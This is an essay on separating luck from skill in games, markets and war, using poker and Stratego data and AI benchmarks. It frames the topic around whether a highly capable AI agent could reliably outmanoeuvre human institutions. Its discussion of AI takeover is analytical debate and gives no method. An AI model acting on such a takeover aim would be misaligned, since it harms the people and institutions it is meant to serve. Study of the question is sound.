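# Luck and Skill in Strategic Success, and What They Imply for Highly Capable AI Agents

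## What luck and skill mean and how they are measured

Results in a card game, a market, a business or a war depend partly on skill and partly on luck. An agent is any person, organisation or computer system that chooses actions in pursuit of goals. Skill is the part of an agent's performance that repeats when it faces the same kind of task again. Luck is the part of an outcome that the agent neither controlled nor could have predicted. Courts ask how much each contributes when they decide whether a game counts as gambling, and investors ask the same when they choose a fund manager. Some people fear that a very capable artificial intelligence (AI) agent could outmanoeuvre governments, companies and other human institutions. Whether it could do so reliably depends on how far winning strategies come from skill.

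A common argument holds that if strategic success is mostly chance, no agent, however intelligent, can count on winning. *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, by the political scientist Alex Weisiger (2025), applies this argument to war. Each side varies its choices to avoid being predictable, so even a perfect intelligence would lose a significant share of the time. For example, the German conquest of France in 1940 relied on a deception about where the main attack would fall. Had the French and British generals recognized the plan sooner, they could have cut off and encircled the attacking army. On this view, an AI might find the best available strategy, but its success would still depend on chance.

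In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, Barak and Edelman reach a similar conclusion from the limits of prediction. They argue that societies contain many agents who are hard to predict, so beyond some time horizon the most sophisticated forecaster does no better than a simple rule of thumb. Extra intelligence therefore brings diminishing returns in long-term strategy, though it may bring large returns in engineering, where people can judge each piece of work on its own merits. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario* gives the example of a chess player a hundred times smarter than any human who has only a king and pawns and loses to an amateur. The amateur wins by having more pieces, not by luck, so any judgement about institutions that start out with armies and treasuries needs to separate resources from luck.

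### Strategy, edge, variance and the kinds of luck

A strategy is a rule for choosing each action based on everything that has happened so far. Barak and Edelman note that leaders of companies and countries need long-term strategies, which nobody can assess with confidence until someone has carried them out. An edge is the average advantage per attempt that skill gives over an opponent or a benchmark. Variance measures how widely results scatter around their average, and its square root, the standard deviation, expresses that scatter in the same units as the results.

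Luck is harder to define. Michael Mauboussin, an investment strategist whose book *The Success Equation* (2012) supplies much of this field's vocabulary, told Knowledge at Wharton that luck exists when something good or bad happens to a person or organisation and a different outcome was reasonably possible. In *Ludometrics*, the statisticians Gilbert and Wells (2018) argue that luck includes more than dice, cards and other things outside every player's control. A novice often beats an experienced player at rock paper scissors, which has no dice, because both choose at the same time without knowing the other's choice. They also discuss an imaginary game in which one player picks an eight-digit number and the other has ten seconds to name the digit of pi at that position. A human can only guess, even though the answer is fixed.

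What counts as luck can depend on who is playing. A computer with a stored table of pi's digits, for example, would win the pi game every time. *The fair reward problem* (Sornette, Wheatley and Cauwels, 2019) describes luck as beginning where a person's model of the system ends and the person has to rely on probabilities. The roll of a fair die is luck for everybody, but many other outcomes may be luck only for the agents playing now.

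### Splitting results into skill and luck

The standard decomposition, which FutureBlind's *How to separate luck and skill* sets out in almost these words, is:

variance of results = variance of skill + variance of luck

It holds when skill and luck are independent. If better players also choose riskier plays, or if early good fortune pays for training that builds skill, the two vary together and the equation needs a further term (twice their covariance). Where independence is a fair approximation, the skill share r is the fraction of the total that skill accounts for:

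r = variance of skill ÷ variance of results

If skill has a variance of 1 and luck a variance of 3, then r = 0.25.

The same number, r, also determines how well one result predicts the next. If an agent's result in each round is the sum of constant skill and fresh luck, only the skill is common to both rounds, so the correlation between them equals r. The best straight-line forecast of the next result is the average plus r times the last result's distance from the average. With r = 0.25, an agent who has just finished two standard deviations above average should expect to finish half a standard deviation above average next time. This is regression to the mean, the tendency of more ordinary results to follow extreme ones. It happens even when the agent has not become worse, because an extremely good result usually includes good luck that does not carry over.

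According to Farnam Street (2012), Mauboussin connects this to a 1973 paper by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. A forecaster has to weigh the base rate (what usually happens to agents of this kind) against the individual case, giving most of the weight to the base rate when luck dominates and to the individual case when skill does. Statisticians use a "shrinkage factor" to set how far to pull a past result back towards the average. Mauboussin's baseball example shows why past results are still informative after this adjustment. Players with hitting streaks of 30 games or more have career batting averages above .300, well over the norm, so such a streak indicates skill, even though many skilled hitters never have one.

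The decomposition also assumes that skill adds to results, but sometimes skill multiplies them. Sornette and colleagues revive William Shockley's argument that a modest edge in each part of a task can become an enormous edge in the whole. Shockley, a physicist, had found productivity gaps of up to a hundredfold between individuals in research laboratories. If finishing a task requires success at ten sub-tasks, and one person is 50% better at each, that person's overall advantage is 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 times. Taking logarithms turns the product back into a sum, so the decomposition can still be used.

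### What repetition does to a small edge

Over many attempts, good and bad luck tend to cancel out, while an advantage in skill accumulates. If a player has a 55% chance of winning each game, their expected lead grows in proportion to the number of games, but the typical deviation from it grows only with the square root of the number of games. The player wins a series of 101 independent games about 84% of the time, and a series of 1,001 more than 99.9% of the time.

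| Chance of winning one game | 11-game series | 101-game series | 1,001-game series |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 55% | 66% | 90% |
| 55% | 63% | 84% | over 99.9% |
| 60% | 75% | 98% | over 99.9% |

Halving the edge roughly quadruples the number of games needed for the same confidence. For the same reason, an activity has no single value of r, because r depends on how many attempts are averaged. If r is 0.25 for one attempt, it is about 0.77 for the average of ten.

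In professional sport, it can take many games for the better team to come out ahead. In *How often does the best team win?*, Lopez, Matthews and Baumer (2017) used a decade of betting odds to estimate team strengths in four North American leagues. With no home advantage, the better of two randomly chosen teams had a median 67% chance of winning a basketball game and a 56% chance in baseball. At those rates, the better team would win a best-of-seven series about 83% of the time in basketball and 63% in baseball. They calculated that baseball's playoffs would need 16 teams and series of about 75 games to favour the strongest teams as much as basketball's do.

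The best team is harder to identify when more teams compete. *How to Choose a Champion* models a league in which the weaker team wins any match with the same fixed probability. In this model, the number of games needed to guarantee that the best team wins the title grows as the cube of the number of teams, so a league twice as large needs about eight times as many games.

All of this assumes that another attempt is possible. The essay *Playing in the dark* (2026) compares shaping history to poker, a game of small edges and high variance, but points out that humanity lives through the arrival of powerful AI only once.

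### Four tests for skill

Researchers can't observe skill directly, so they infer it from patterns in results. Most often they look for persistence, which means that those who did well in one period tend to do well in the next. In a game of pure chance, past results don't predict future ones, so a reliable correlation between periods is evidence of skill, and under the assumptions above it estimates r. Mauboussin prefers on-base percentage to batting average for measuring baseball hitters partly because it correlates better from one season to the next. *Beyond Chance* (2015) describes an earlier study by Croson, Fishman and Pope, who found that high finishes in poker tournaments predicted later ones, and that skill differences among the poker players were similar to those among professional golfers.

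Persistence understates skill when skill itself changes. Lopez and colleagues found that estimated team strengths moved 31% to 46% of the way back to the league average from one season to the next, and one likely reason is that the worst teams get first choice of new players. Persistence overstates skill when something else persists, such as money or a good starting position. A wealthy club, for example, may win every year because of its money.

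Another test compares real results with those that chance alone would produce. If every game were a coin toss, a team's share of wins over n games would have a variance of 0.25 ÷ n. Mauboussin's method, as Gilbert and Wells describe it, divides this variance by the variance observed across teams and treats the quotient as the share due to luck. *Luck is Hard to Beat* (Aoki, 2017) applied the same basic comparison to 1,503 seasons in 198 leagues of basketball, soccer, volleyball and handball, comparing final standings with those of perfectly balanced leagues. It found that luck played a substantial role even in the most competitive championships.

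Chance affects a team's share of wins more in a shorter season. If chance alone decided games, the standard deviation in the share of wins would be 12.5 percentage points over a 16-game American football season and about 4 points over baseball's 162 games. Mauboussin therefore ranks American football as high in luck. Gilbert and Wells find larger differences in effective skill between football teams than between baseball teams. Both can be right, because Mauboussin measures luck over a season, while Gilbert and Wells estimate it per match.

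Researchers can also identify skilled players in advance and compare their later results with everyone else's. In *The Role of Skill Versus Luck in Poker*, Levitt and Miles (2011) identified 720 strong players using rankings and results from before the 2010 World Series of Poker, so hindsight could not have affected the selection. At the 2010 event, those players earned an average return of 30.5% on their entry fees, while everyone else lost 15.6%. Any such list misclassifies some players, which shrinks the measured gap, so Levitt and Miles treat it as a lower bound on the role of skill.

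The fourth test uses the spread of ratings. In the Elo system, which chess federations use, a player's rating rises after a better result than expected and falls after a worse one. For players A and B the expected score of A is:

1 ÷ (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) ÷ 400))

In the Elo system, a lead of 100 rating points means an expected score of 0.64. Duersch, Lambrecht and Oechssler (2017), in *Measuring Skill and Chance in Games*, fitted Elo ratings to several games and used their standard deviation to measure skill. In a game of pure chance, players' ratings should be nearly equal. The spread is wide in chess and much narrower in poker.

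However, a narrow spread can come from either luck or evenly matched players. In *Luck, skill, and depth of competition in games and social hierarchies*, Jerdee and Newman (2023) separate these causes with a model in which a coin toss decides some contests and skill decides the rest. They define one "level" as the skill gap at which the better player wins 73% of the time, and "depth of competition" as the number of levels between a typical pair. The depth was about 1.2 for online chess players and about 100 for captive hyenas in a dominance hierarchy. Chess has many levels from beginner to grandmaster, but a tournament restricted to masters contains few of them. When depth is low, a lucky game and an even match are hard to distinguish with this model, because both produce results close to 50–50.

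### Survivorship bias and the paradox of skill

Every one of these tests fails if the losers are missing from the data. Survivorship bias is the error of studying only winners, which hides those who did the same things and failed. If 1,024 people each call ten coin tosses, on average one of them will get all ten right, but that person's method won't explain the result. Mauboussin describes two companies that follow similar strategies. One succeeds wildly, the other disappears, and observers credit the strategy for the success. Levitt and Miles found a subtler form of the bias in the tournament data of Croson and colleagues, which covered only players who had reached the prize money. Bold players are eliminated early more often but hold more chips when they survive, so they look more skilled than they are in a sample of survivors.

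Even with complete data, skill can seem to disappear as people get better. Mauboussin took what he calls the paradox of skill from the biologist Stephen Jay Gould, who wondered why no baseball player had hit over .400 since Ted Williams in 1941. Gould concluded that wider recruitment and better coaching had made all players better, and that the differences between them had shrunk. Advisor Perspectives' *Luck versus Skill in Investing* (2012) reports Mauboussin's estimate that a hitter four standard deviations above average in 2011, as Williams was in 1941, would have hit .380.

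Suppose the variance of luck in the variance equation stays at 3. If the standard deviation of skill falls from 3 to 1, its variance falls from 9 to 1, and r drops from 0.75 to 0.25. Luck now accounts for most of the differences between competitors, even though the variance of luck has not changed and every competitor may have improved.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

The measure r describes how much luck explains differences among present competitors, so it depends on which competitors are included. Gilbert and Wells make this dependence explicit, and warn that any game will usually seem to depend on luck when the sample is elite players. They also point out that a game can be high in both skill and luck. Poker rewards years of study, but the outcome of a single hand is still quite arbitrary.

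Headroom, meaning how far performance could rise above the best humans, can be large even when competitors differ little in skill. Between 1932 and 2008, the gap between the winner and the twentieth-place runner in the Olympic marathon shrank from 40 minutes to 9, but the winning time also fell by about 25 minutes, so the narrowing gap was no guide to how much faster people could run. In data on the world's leading chess players, Gilbert and Wells attributed about 64% of the variation in single-game performance to fluctuation and the rest to lasting differences between players. Yet programs on ordinary laptops play so well that, as Barak and Edelman observe, no meaningful contest with the best humans is possible.

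The room to improve on human performance may be much smaller elsewhere. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that some tasks have a high "irreducible error", a floor set by randomness in the world, and that trained humans are already close to it. Their two examples are forecasting geopolitical events and persuading people to act against their own interests. A reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, says both claims have already been falsified or soon will be. A low r among human forecasters could not settle this dispute, because it is about the distance between the best humans and the floor.

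An agent can reduce its exposure to luck by playing more rounds, spreading its stakes, gathering information before committing, or changing the contest itself. Mauboussin's rule of thumb is that the favourite should simplify the game and the underdog should complicate it, as David did when he took off his armour and fought Goliath with a sling. An agent can also make up for limited foresight by influencing events. A commenter on the LessWrong essay *Superintelligence is not omniscience* accepts that an observer with finite precision knows essentially nothing about a chaotic system beyond some horizon. But the commenter adds that an agent able to nudge the system even slightly could in principle steer it far into the future, given precise enough measurements and models. That precision may be out of reach, and in a society many other agents are also nudging the system.

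Opponents can also limit how much skill matters. A player who picks each symbol in rock paper scissors with probability one third has even odds against any opponent, however intelligent. Weisiger's point about unpredictability in war draws on the same theory. But in a lopsided contest, optimal random play guarantees a side only the value of its position, which may be low. People who try to be random also often fall into patterns.

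The role of luck then depends largely on whether a strategic aim rests on a single bet. An agent pursuing a large goal makes many smaller decisions, and if it can recover from a mistake in any of them, they are more like a long series of bets than a single one. The German advance through the Ardennes in 1940 was closer to a single bet, because one early failure could have cost Germany the attacking army.

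## Measuring skill in poker

Poker is well suited to studying luck because anyone can calculate the odds of any deal. Regular players also play many hands, while generals and company founders get far fewer comparable attempts. The most active player in the online data behind *Beyond Chance* played about 765,000 hands in one year.

Most research concerns no-limit Texas hold'em. Each player receives two private cards, and the dealer turns up five shared cards in three stages. Players bet before the first stage and after each one, and may bet all their chips whenever it is their turn. A player wins the pot by making everyone else fold or by holding the best five-card hand at the end. Skill lies largely in inferring opponents' cards from their bets while revealing little about one's own. Players usually measure their edge in big blinds won per 100 hands (bb/100), where the big blind is the larger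 of the two forced bets that open each hand.

### Whether good players stay good

Levitt and Miles found that strong players earned a 30.5% return at the 2010 World Series of Poker, a summer of tournaments in Las Vegas, while everyone else lost 15.6%. Part of this gap comes from a few very large prizes. About 90% of the entrants in a typical tournament win nothing, and one tournament, the Main Event, took 36% of all the money that players staked that summer. Without the Main Event, the gap is about half as large, though the strong players still returned 9.8% while the others lost 13.8%. The average entrant had to lose something because the venue kept about 7.5% of the fees. The strong players were only 12% more likely than the average entrant to win any prize, and 19% more likely to reach the final table.

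Online play provides far more data. In *Beyond Chance*, Potter van Loon and colleagues analysed 456 million player-hand observations (one player taking part in one hand) from the year to September 2010. They split the year in half, ranked everyone who played at least 1,000 hands in the first half, and followed them through the second. Counting every hand equally, the top tenth won 5.1 bb/100 in the second half and the bottom tenth lost 5.9, before the site's commission, which cost players 16 bb/100 on average. After commission, only 32% of all players made money.

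A player's rank in the first half of the year only weakly predicted their rank in the second, with a correlation of 0.07 to 0.10 depending on the stakes. This is partly because wild or infrequent players tend to land at both extremes of a ranking by win rate. Potter van Loon and colleagues therefore also ranked players by how many standard errors their win rate lay above zero. On this ranking, players in the top tenth finished there again 20.7% of the time, about twice the rate expected by chance. Players in the top 1% finished in the top 1% again 11.4% of the time, more than eleven times the chance rate.

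The same data show how much averaging matters. Players' win rates in the first half explained 2.2% of the differences in their win rates in the second. When the researchers pooled players of similar rank into 100 teams, each with about two million hands in the first half, the teams' first-half win rates explained 66.7% of the differences in the second, because much of the luck had cancelled out.

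Persistence could have a cause other than skill. Players who lose early may run out of money and stop, so later hands don't dilute their bad streak, and players with small budgets would show this pattern in every period. To rule this out, the researchers repeated the test with the same number of hands for every player and still found persistence.

### How many hands skill needs

*Beyond Chance* uses a simple model to find when skill outweighs luck. Suppose skill decides who finishes ahead with probability s, and a coin toss decides otherwise. The better player then finishes ahead with probability s + (1 − s) ÷ 2. Skill outweighs luck when s exceeds one half, which puts that probability above 75%. In simulations that drew hands at random from the records of the best and worst 1% of players, the best finished ahead more than 75% of the time after 1,471 hands, or roughly 19 to 25 hours at one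 table. For the best and worst 10%, passing 75% took 6,512 hands.

Those comparisons set very good players against very bad ones. A strong professional wins about 5 bb/100, according to *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026). The simulation results imply a standard deviation of about 85 bb/100 per player at ordinary online tables, which seat about six. Simulated two-player (heads-up) games in *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) imply a higher standard deviation, about 130 bb/100.

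A player with an edge of 5 big blinds per 100 hands and a standard deviation of 90 has an expected profit of 500 big blinds after 10,000 hands. The standard deviation of that total is 900, so the player is ahead only about 71% of the time. After 100,000 hands, the expected profit is ten times larger, at 5,000, but the standard deviation has grown only to about 2,850, so the player is ahead about 96% of the time.

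| Hands played | Chance of being ahead, standard deviation 90 | Chance of being ahead, standard deviation 130 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 57% | 55% |
| 10,000 | 71% | 65% |
| 100,000 | 96% | 89% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A professional who plays 10,000 hands, which takes well over 100 hours at one table, still has almost a 30% chance of losing money, even before commission.

### Poker compared with chess

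Duersch and colleagues wanted a benchmark that courts could use. In the Elo system, each match changes a player's rating by k × (actual score − expected score). A large k makes ratings respond quickly to real improvement, but also to lucky results. Sports federations set k by various rules of thumb. For each game, Duersch and colleagues instead chose the k whose ratings best predicted the results, and called these "best-fit" ratings. Among players with at least 25 matches, the standard deviation of these ratings was 171.7 points in chess and 22.9 in heads-up poker.

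To interpret those numbers, they took 4.25 million chess results, replaced a random half with random outcomes that included draws as often as real chess does, and recalculated the players' ratings. The ratings in this "50%-chess" had a standard deviation of 44.9, still about twice that of poker. They had to replace roughly three quarters of the chess results to bring the spread down to poker's. By this standard, a single poker match depends mostly on chance.

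A heads-up poker player one standard deviation better than the opponent wins 53.3% of matches, compared with 72.9% in chess. With a 53.3% win rate, the better player needs 105 matches to have a 75% chance of winning more than half of them. Heidelberg University's press release, *Skat and Poker* (2020), states that after about 100 games the better player is "75 per cent more likely" to have won more than the opponent. Read literally, that would mean a 64% chance (odds of 1.75 to 1), rather than the paper's 75% (odds of 3 to 1). A "game" here is a whole tournament with a $3.50 entry fee, which continues until one player holds all the chips, so it is much longer than a hand.

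*Beyond Chance*, by Potter van Loon and colleagues, uses the same 75% threshold as Duersch and colleagues. The two studies seem to disagree about whether skill or luck predominates in poker mainly because Duersch and colleagues apply the threshold to one match, while Potter van Loon and colleagues calculate how many hands it takes to reach it. A court therefore has to choose a length of play before it can decide which predominates.

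Duersch and colleagues give two reasons why some people can make a living from poker even though chance decides so much of a match. Online professionals play for many hours a day, often at several tables, so a small edge adds up. They also look for weak opponents. In the poker data, the average rating gap between two opponents was 1.32 standard deviations, twice the figure for chess, where players mostly meet others of similar strength. The ability to choose one's opponents is valuable, but a rating that adjusts for each opponent's strength doesn't measure it.

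### Superhuman programs and the problem of proof

Computer programs eventually showed that it is possible to play poker better than the best humans, though the luck of the cards at first made this hard to prove. In 2015 a program called Claudico played 80,000 heads-up hands against four professionals over seven days. It lost by more than 9 bb/100, a huge margin by professional standards, but Burch and colleagues describe the result as only on the edge of statistical significance. With the standard deviation of 130 given above, the standard error after 80,000 hands is about 4.6 bb/100, so a margin of 9 is just under two standard errors.

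In 2017, the program Libratus beat four top professionals at heads-up (two-player) no-limit poker. They played from morning to evening for 20 days, with $200,000 in prize money (*Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, 2026). Computing Libratus's strategy took more than 15 million core-hours (one core-hour is one processor core running for an hour), according to Li, Wang and Huang (2026) in *PokerSkill*. Programs of this kind play the game repeatedly, adjusting their choices until they approach a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a player who uses an equilibrium strategy and takes each seat equally often cannot lose on average, whatever the opponent does. Pinheiro (2026), in *Poker AI*, describes a later program, Pluribus, that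 extended superhuman play to tables with several players. In one test, a single copy of Pluribus played against five humans.

By one measure, luck determines three quarters of the result in the game, but these programs could still reliably beat the best human players over a long enough match.

### How AIVAT removes luck

Researchers can shorten the match by removing part of the luck from the results. AIVAT, a method by Burch and colleagues, does this without favouring either player on average. It requires knowing the exact odds of every card and the full strategy of at least one player, usually the program.

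AIVAT begins with a rough estimate of what each position is worth to the program. Suppose one card in four would help the program, and the estimate is +40 chips after a helpful card and −8 after any other. The average over all possible cards is 4 chips. If a helpful card comes, AIVAT subtracts 36 chips from the program's result, because the card was worth 36 more than average. If another card comes, it adds 12. These corrections average zero, since ¼ × (−36) + ¾ × 12 = 0. They would still average zero if the estimates were badly wrong, because each correction is the average estimate minus the estimate for the card that came. Poor estimates therefore leave more luck in the result without biasing it.

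The program's own choices are another source of luck. Good poker requires some randomness, so a program might bluff with a certain hand 30% of the time, and whether it bluffs on a given occasion can decide a large pot. Since the evaluators know these probabilities, AIVAT can correct for each choice the same way it corrects for the cards dealt.

In its remaining step, AIVAT averages the result over all the private cards the program could have held, weighted by how likely the program was to make the same bets with each hand. It can do this because the opponent cannot see those cards, and so would have acted the same way if the program had made the same bets with a different hand.

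Burch and colleagues proved that the final estimate is unbiased. In a test on a million heads-up hands, it cut the standard deviation from 26 chips a hand to about 8. The number of hands needed for a given precision is proportional to the square of the standard deviation, so a match can be about ten times shorter. A simpler method is to deal the same cards twice with the seats swapped, as Softmax does in an online poker ladder for AI programs. This cancels the luck of the deal but not that of the players' random choices. Neither method works for a business or a war, because nobody knows the odds of each event or can rerun the same situation with the sides swapped.

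### Language models against a poker program

Provost and colleagues used AIVAT to test language models with no special training for poker. Each model played 5,000 heads-up hands against GTO Wizard AI, a program that approximates equilibrium play. The table gives results in bb/100 for some of the models and for a player who folds at every opportunity.

| Player | Raw result | Luck-adjusted result | Standard error of adjusted result |
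|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, extra-high reasoning | −26.3 | −16.0 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.4, extra-high reasoning | +29.1 | −17.8 | 3.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +20.9 | −20.4 | 4.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −30.4 | −30.8 | 2.3 |
| Always fold | −63.1 | −64.6 | 1.7 |
| GPT-4 | −173.1 | −136.2 | 13.1 |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 won chips from GTO Wizard AI, a superhuman poker program, but their luck-adjusted results show clear losses. GPT-5.4 won 29 bb/100. Averaging over the hands the program could have held reduced that to 5.5. Favourable cards accounted for another 9.6, and random choices by the program that happened to favour GPT-5.4 accounted for 13.8, which leaves a loss of 17.8 bb/100.

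The differences between the top three models are too small, relative to their standard errors, to rank them. Progress over time is much clearer. GPT-4 did far worse than a player who always folds, but losses by OpenAI's models fell from 136 to 16 bb/100 in under three years. For comparison, GTO Wizard AI beat Slumbot, the 2018 champion among poker programs, by 19.4 bb/100, so on this measure the best language models of March 2026 were about as good as a specialist champion from eight years earlier.

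Some of the models' losses came from misreading their cards. GPT-5.3 misread about 2% of its hands, usually by confusing two cards of the same suit with two of different suits. The models also varied their play too little, which made their cards easier to guess. This benchmark does not penalise that, because GTO Wizard AI does not adapt to its opponent. The models would probably lose by more against an opponent that did.

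Li and colleagues reported stronger results in May 2026. Playing without help, the newer GPT-5.5 lost 13.2 bb/100 to the same program. The researchers then added software that identifies the situation, supplies relevant advice from a library written by expert human players, and restricts the model to reasonable actions. GPT-5.5's loss fell to 5.7 bb/100, and the losses of two Claude models also fell by about half or more. Li and colleagues argue that the models already knew the principles of good poker but failed to pick the right one at the right moment. If so, part of poker skill is applying knowledge consistently, and better procedures can supply that part without further training.

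### What model tournaments can show

Other contests pit language models against one another. In February 2026, Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a platform for data-science competitions, added heads-up poker to their Game Arena, with a leaderboard and a three-day knockout tournament for the top eight models. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) presents poker as a test of whether models can "overcome the luck of the deal". The knockout tests this less well than the leaderboard because one unlucky match eliminates a model.

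A player can also win many chips without scoring highly on measures of skill. *Poker Arena*, a 2026 benchmark, ran seven models through 50 sessions of 1,000 hands and scored them on nine aspects of play, such as how well they sized their bets. Claude Opus 4.6 won $15,730 in chips and finished first in 14 sessions, but ranked fifth on the average of the nine scores. Seven equal players would each win about seven sessions, so luck is unlikely to explain all 14 wins. However, a bold style produces more first places, and the nine scores may also omit or mismeasure some of what wins chips.

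PokerBattle.ai, a five-day event in 2025, drew more press attention. Nine models started with $100,000 each and played at tables with a $20 big blind. SweetSoftPillow's *AI Poker Tournament Results* reports that after 3,799 hands each, OpenAI's o3 finished first with a profit of $36,691, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with $33,641 and Grok with $28,796. TechRadar's *OpenAI beats Google, Meta, and Grok in all-AI poker tournament* attributes o3's win to playing the most consistently.

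The gap between first and second was $3,050, or 152.5 big blinds, which is about 4 bb/100. With a standard deviation of 90 bb/100, each model's total would vary by about 555 big blinds from luck, and the difference between two models by about 785, or $15,700, which is five times the actual gap. Two equally skilled models would finish at least this far apart about 85% of the time, so the result is no evidence that o3 played better than Claude. If o3 had a true edge of 4 bb/100 over Claude, each model would need to play about 400,000 hands for the gap to reach two standard errors, more than 100 times as many as they played.

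The event did reveal differences in skill between some of the players. Meta's Llama 4 lost its entire $100,000, or 5,000 big blinds, which is about nine times the standard deviation for a single model. Even if the true standard deviation were twice the one assumed here, bad luck alone would be a very poor explanation for the loss.

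## Superhuman play in Stratego and other games of hidden information

The board game Stratego has no dice or shuffled cards, yet its best players regularly lose to one another. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on their own side of a 10-by-10 board, and the two then take turns moving one piece. When a piece moves onto an enemy piece, the players reveal both. The higher-ranked piece usually wins, and pieces of equal rank are both removed. Bombs and the Flag cannot move. A player wins by capturing the opponent's Flag or by leaving the opponent with no legal move.

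All the luck in Stratego comes from what the players cannot see. An opponent can start with any of more than 10³³ arrangements of pieces, compared with 1,326 possible two-card hands in Texas hold'em. The most successful methods for games like poker need more computation as the amount of hidden information grows, and Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) explain in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* that this rules them out for Stratego.

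### Why good players have to gamble

Suppose a defender can hide the Flag in either of two corners, and the attacker has time to attack only one. If the attacker picks the corner with the Flag, the attack succeeds half the time in the left corner and always in the right. A defender who always chose the left corner would lose half the time to an attacker who noticed.

The defender does better by using the left corner two thirds of the time. The attacker then wins one game in three whichever corner they choose, since ⅔ × ½ and ⅓ × 1 both equal ⅓. An attacker who also mixes their choices well can guarantee that win rate, so no defender, however intelligent, can reduce it.

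A real game contains many such decisions, and how often a player should bluff in one situation depends on how often they bluff in others. Strong players therefore have to randomise and accept risks. Max Roelofs, three times runner-up at the world championship, says this makes the margins between the best humans very small.

### How Ataraxos works

Sokota and colleagues built a program, Ataraxos, that learned Stratego entirely by playing against itself. One neural network places the 40 pieces, and another chooses the moves and estimates the chance of winning from each position. Training raises the probability of decisions that led to wins.

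In games of hidden information, this simple recipe can keep cycling through the same strategies. A learner that has played too much rock in rock paper scissors will shift to paper, then to scissors, then back to rock, without settling on an even mixture. Sokota and colleagues damp these cycles by penalising the networks for straying too far from random play and by limiting how much each update can change them. They relax the penalty and shrink the updates together as training goes on. When they reduced the randomness of play too quickly, the program improved fast at first, but then lost much of its capacity to learn and often became easy to exploit.

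The researchers trained another network to estimate the identities of the opponent's hidden pieces. The self-play data included the true position of every piece, so this network could learn which arrangements usually accompany which visible behaviour. Before each move, Ataraxos uses the network to sample plausible arrangements. It then plays out each candidate move up to 40 turns ahead and averages the estimated chances of winning. The whole process takes about 1.3 seconds per move.

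Ataraxos shifts its usual probabilities towards the moves with better averages, then picks a move at random using the adjusted probabilities. When the researchers removed the term that keeps these probabilities close to the move network's original ones, the program's Elo rating fell from 2,218 to 1,733, below the 2,095 it achieves without search. They attribute the drop to the unrestrained search exploiting quirks of its simulated opponent that other opponents do not share.

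### The results against humans

Ataraxos played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, who has won four world championships and spent more than 600 weeks at the top of the rankings. It won 15, lost 1 and drew 4, a score of 85% if a draw counts as half a win. Niemeijer received $1,000 for taking part, plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. Ataraxos also won 38 of 40 demonstration games against attendees at the world championship in August 2025.

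If the 16 decisive games against Niemeijer had been coin tosses, Ataraxos would have had about a 1 in 3,900 chance of winning at least 15. Sokota and colleagues warn that the games were far from independent, because between games Niemeijer could look for weaknesses and change his approach. He also knew that Ataraxos would not adapt to him, which the three-time world champion Vincent de Boer considered a large handicap for the program. This makes the probability unreliable, but the lack of independence probably helped Niemeijer. Poker researchers needed tens of thousands of hands to measure a program's edge over professionals. Twenty games were enough for Ataraxos because its edge was much larger relative to the luck in each game.

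Luck matters more in Barrage, a version of Stratego with only eight pieces a side. Sokota and colleagues trained a separate program for it, which won all four of its 50-game series against three of the world's top four players, with scores from 55% to 74%. In the closest series, it beat Niemeijer 26–21 with search switched off, and an equally skilled player would do at least that well about 28% of the time. With search switched on, it beat him 31–14. Over all four series it won 122 games and lost 64, a margin that luck cannot plausibly explain.

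An earlier program, DeepNash, had looked close to this level. DeepMind (2022) reported that it had reached an all-time top-three ranking among human experts on Gravon, then described as the biggest online Stratego platform. Sokota and colleagues reply that most players had already left Gravon, and that DeepNash's opponents did not know they were facing a program. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, and most of the highest-ranked players who tried it beat it. DeepNash trained on about 5.5 billion games, and Sokota and colleagues estimate that the computing cost between $3 million and $4.5 million. Ataraxos trained on 163 million games for less than $8,000.

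### What the thin margins had hidden

Ataraxos scored 85% against the most decorated player in Stratego's history, which shows that the best humans played far below the best possible level, even though they differed little from one another. Before this result, the thin margins between top players could also have meant that the game's unavoidable gambles outweighed any difference in skill, in which case even a perfect player would have won only slightly more than half the time.

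When DeepNash appeared, one commenter in the forum thread *DeepMind on Stratego, an imperfect information game* guessed that a reasonably strong player who took big gambles "could beat God 10-20% of the time". Another was confident that the top human players were nowhere near the highest level a human could reach. Both claims still look reasonable. Niemeijer won 15% of the points against Ataraxos, mostly through draws, and Ataraxos is not perfect, since Sokota and colleagues list several ways to make it stronger.

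Players who faced Ataraxos described it as "preternaturally lucky", because its gambles paid off and it always seemed to have the right pieces in the right places. If this happens in game after game, most of it is skill. A well-placed army benefits from more of the possible surprises, which an opponent will find hard to tell from luck. Players also found it harder to identify Ataraxos's pieces from their movements than a human opponent's. It used some bluffs that humans consider far too risky, and about a third of the time it left its Flag without the usual wall of Bombs.

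### Generals.io and Diplomacy

Zhang and Sandholm (2026) built the first superhuman program for Fog of War chess, in which players cannot see the whole board. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, did the same for an online war game. Players expand across a grid, see only the squares in or next to their own territory, and try to capture the square that holds the opponent's general. Land produces troops, so a small early mistake can become decisive.

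The Generals.io agent beat the two highest-rated humans 189–67 and 32–18. The second record is much weaker evidence of greater skill, since an equally skilled player would win at least 32 of 50 games about 3% of the time. However, the agent also won 82.5% of its 1,147 rated games over two months and led the public rankings in all ten weeks. Each turn lasts half a second, so part of its advantage may come from quick, tireless attention rather than better strategy.

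Even so, the two top humans won 26% and 36% of their games against it. It would win a long series against either of them, but in a single game both would have a real chance.

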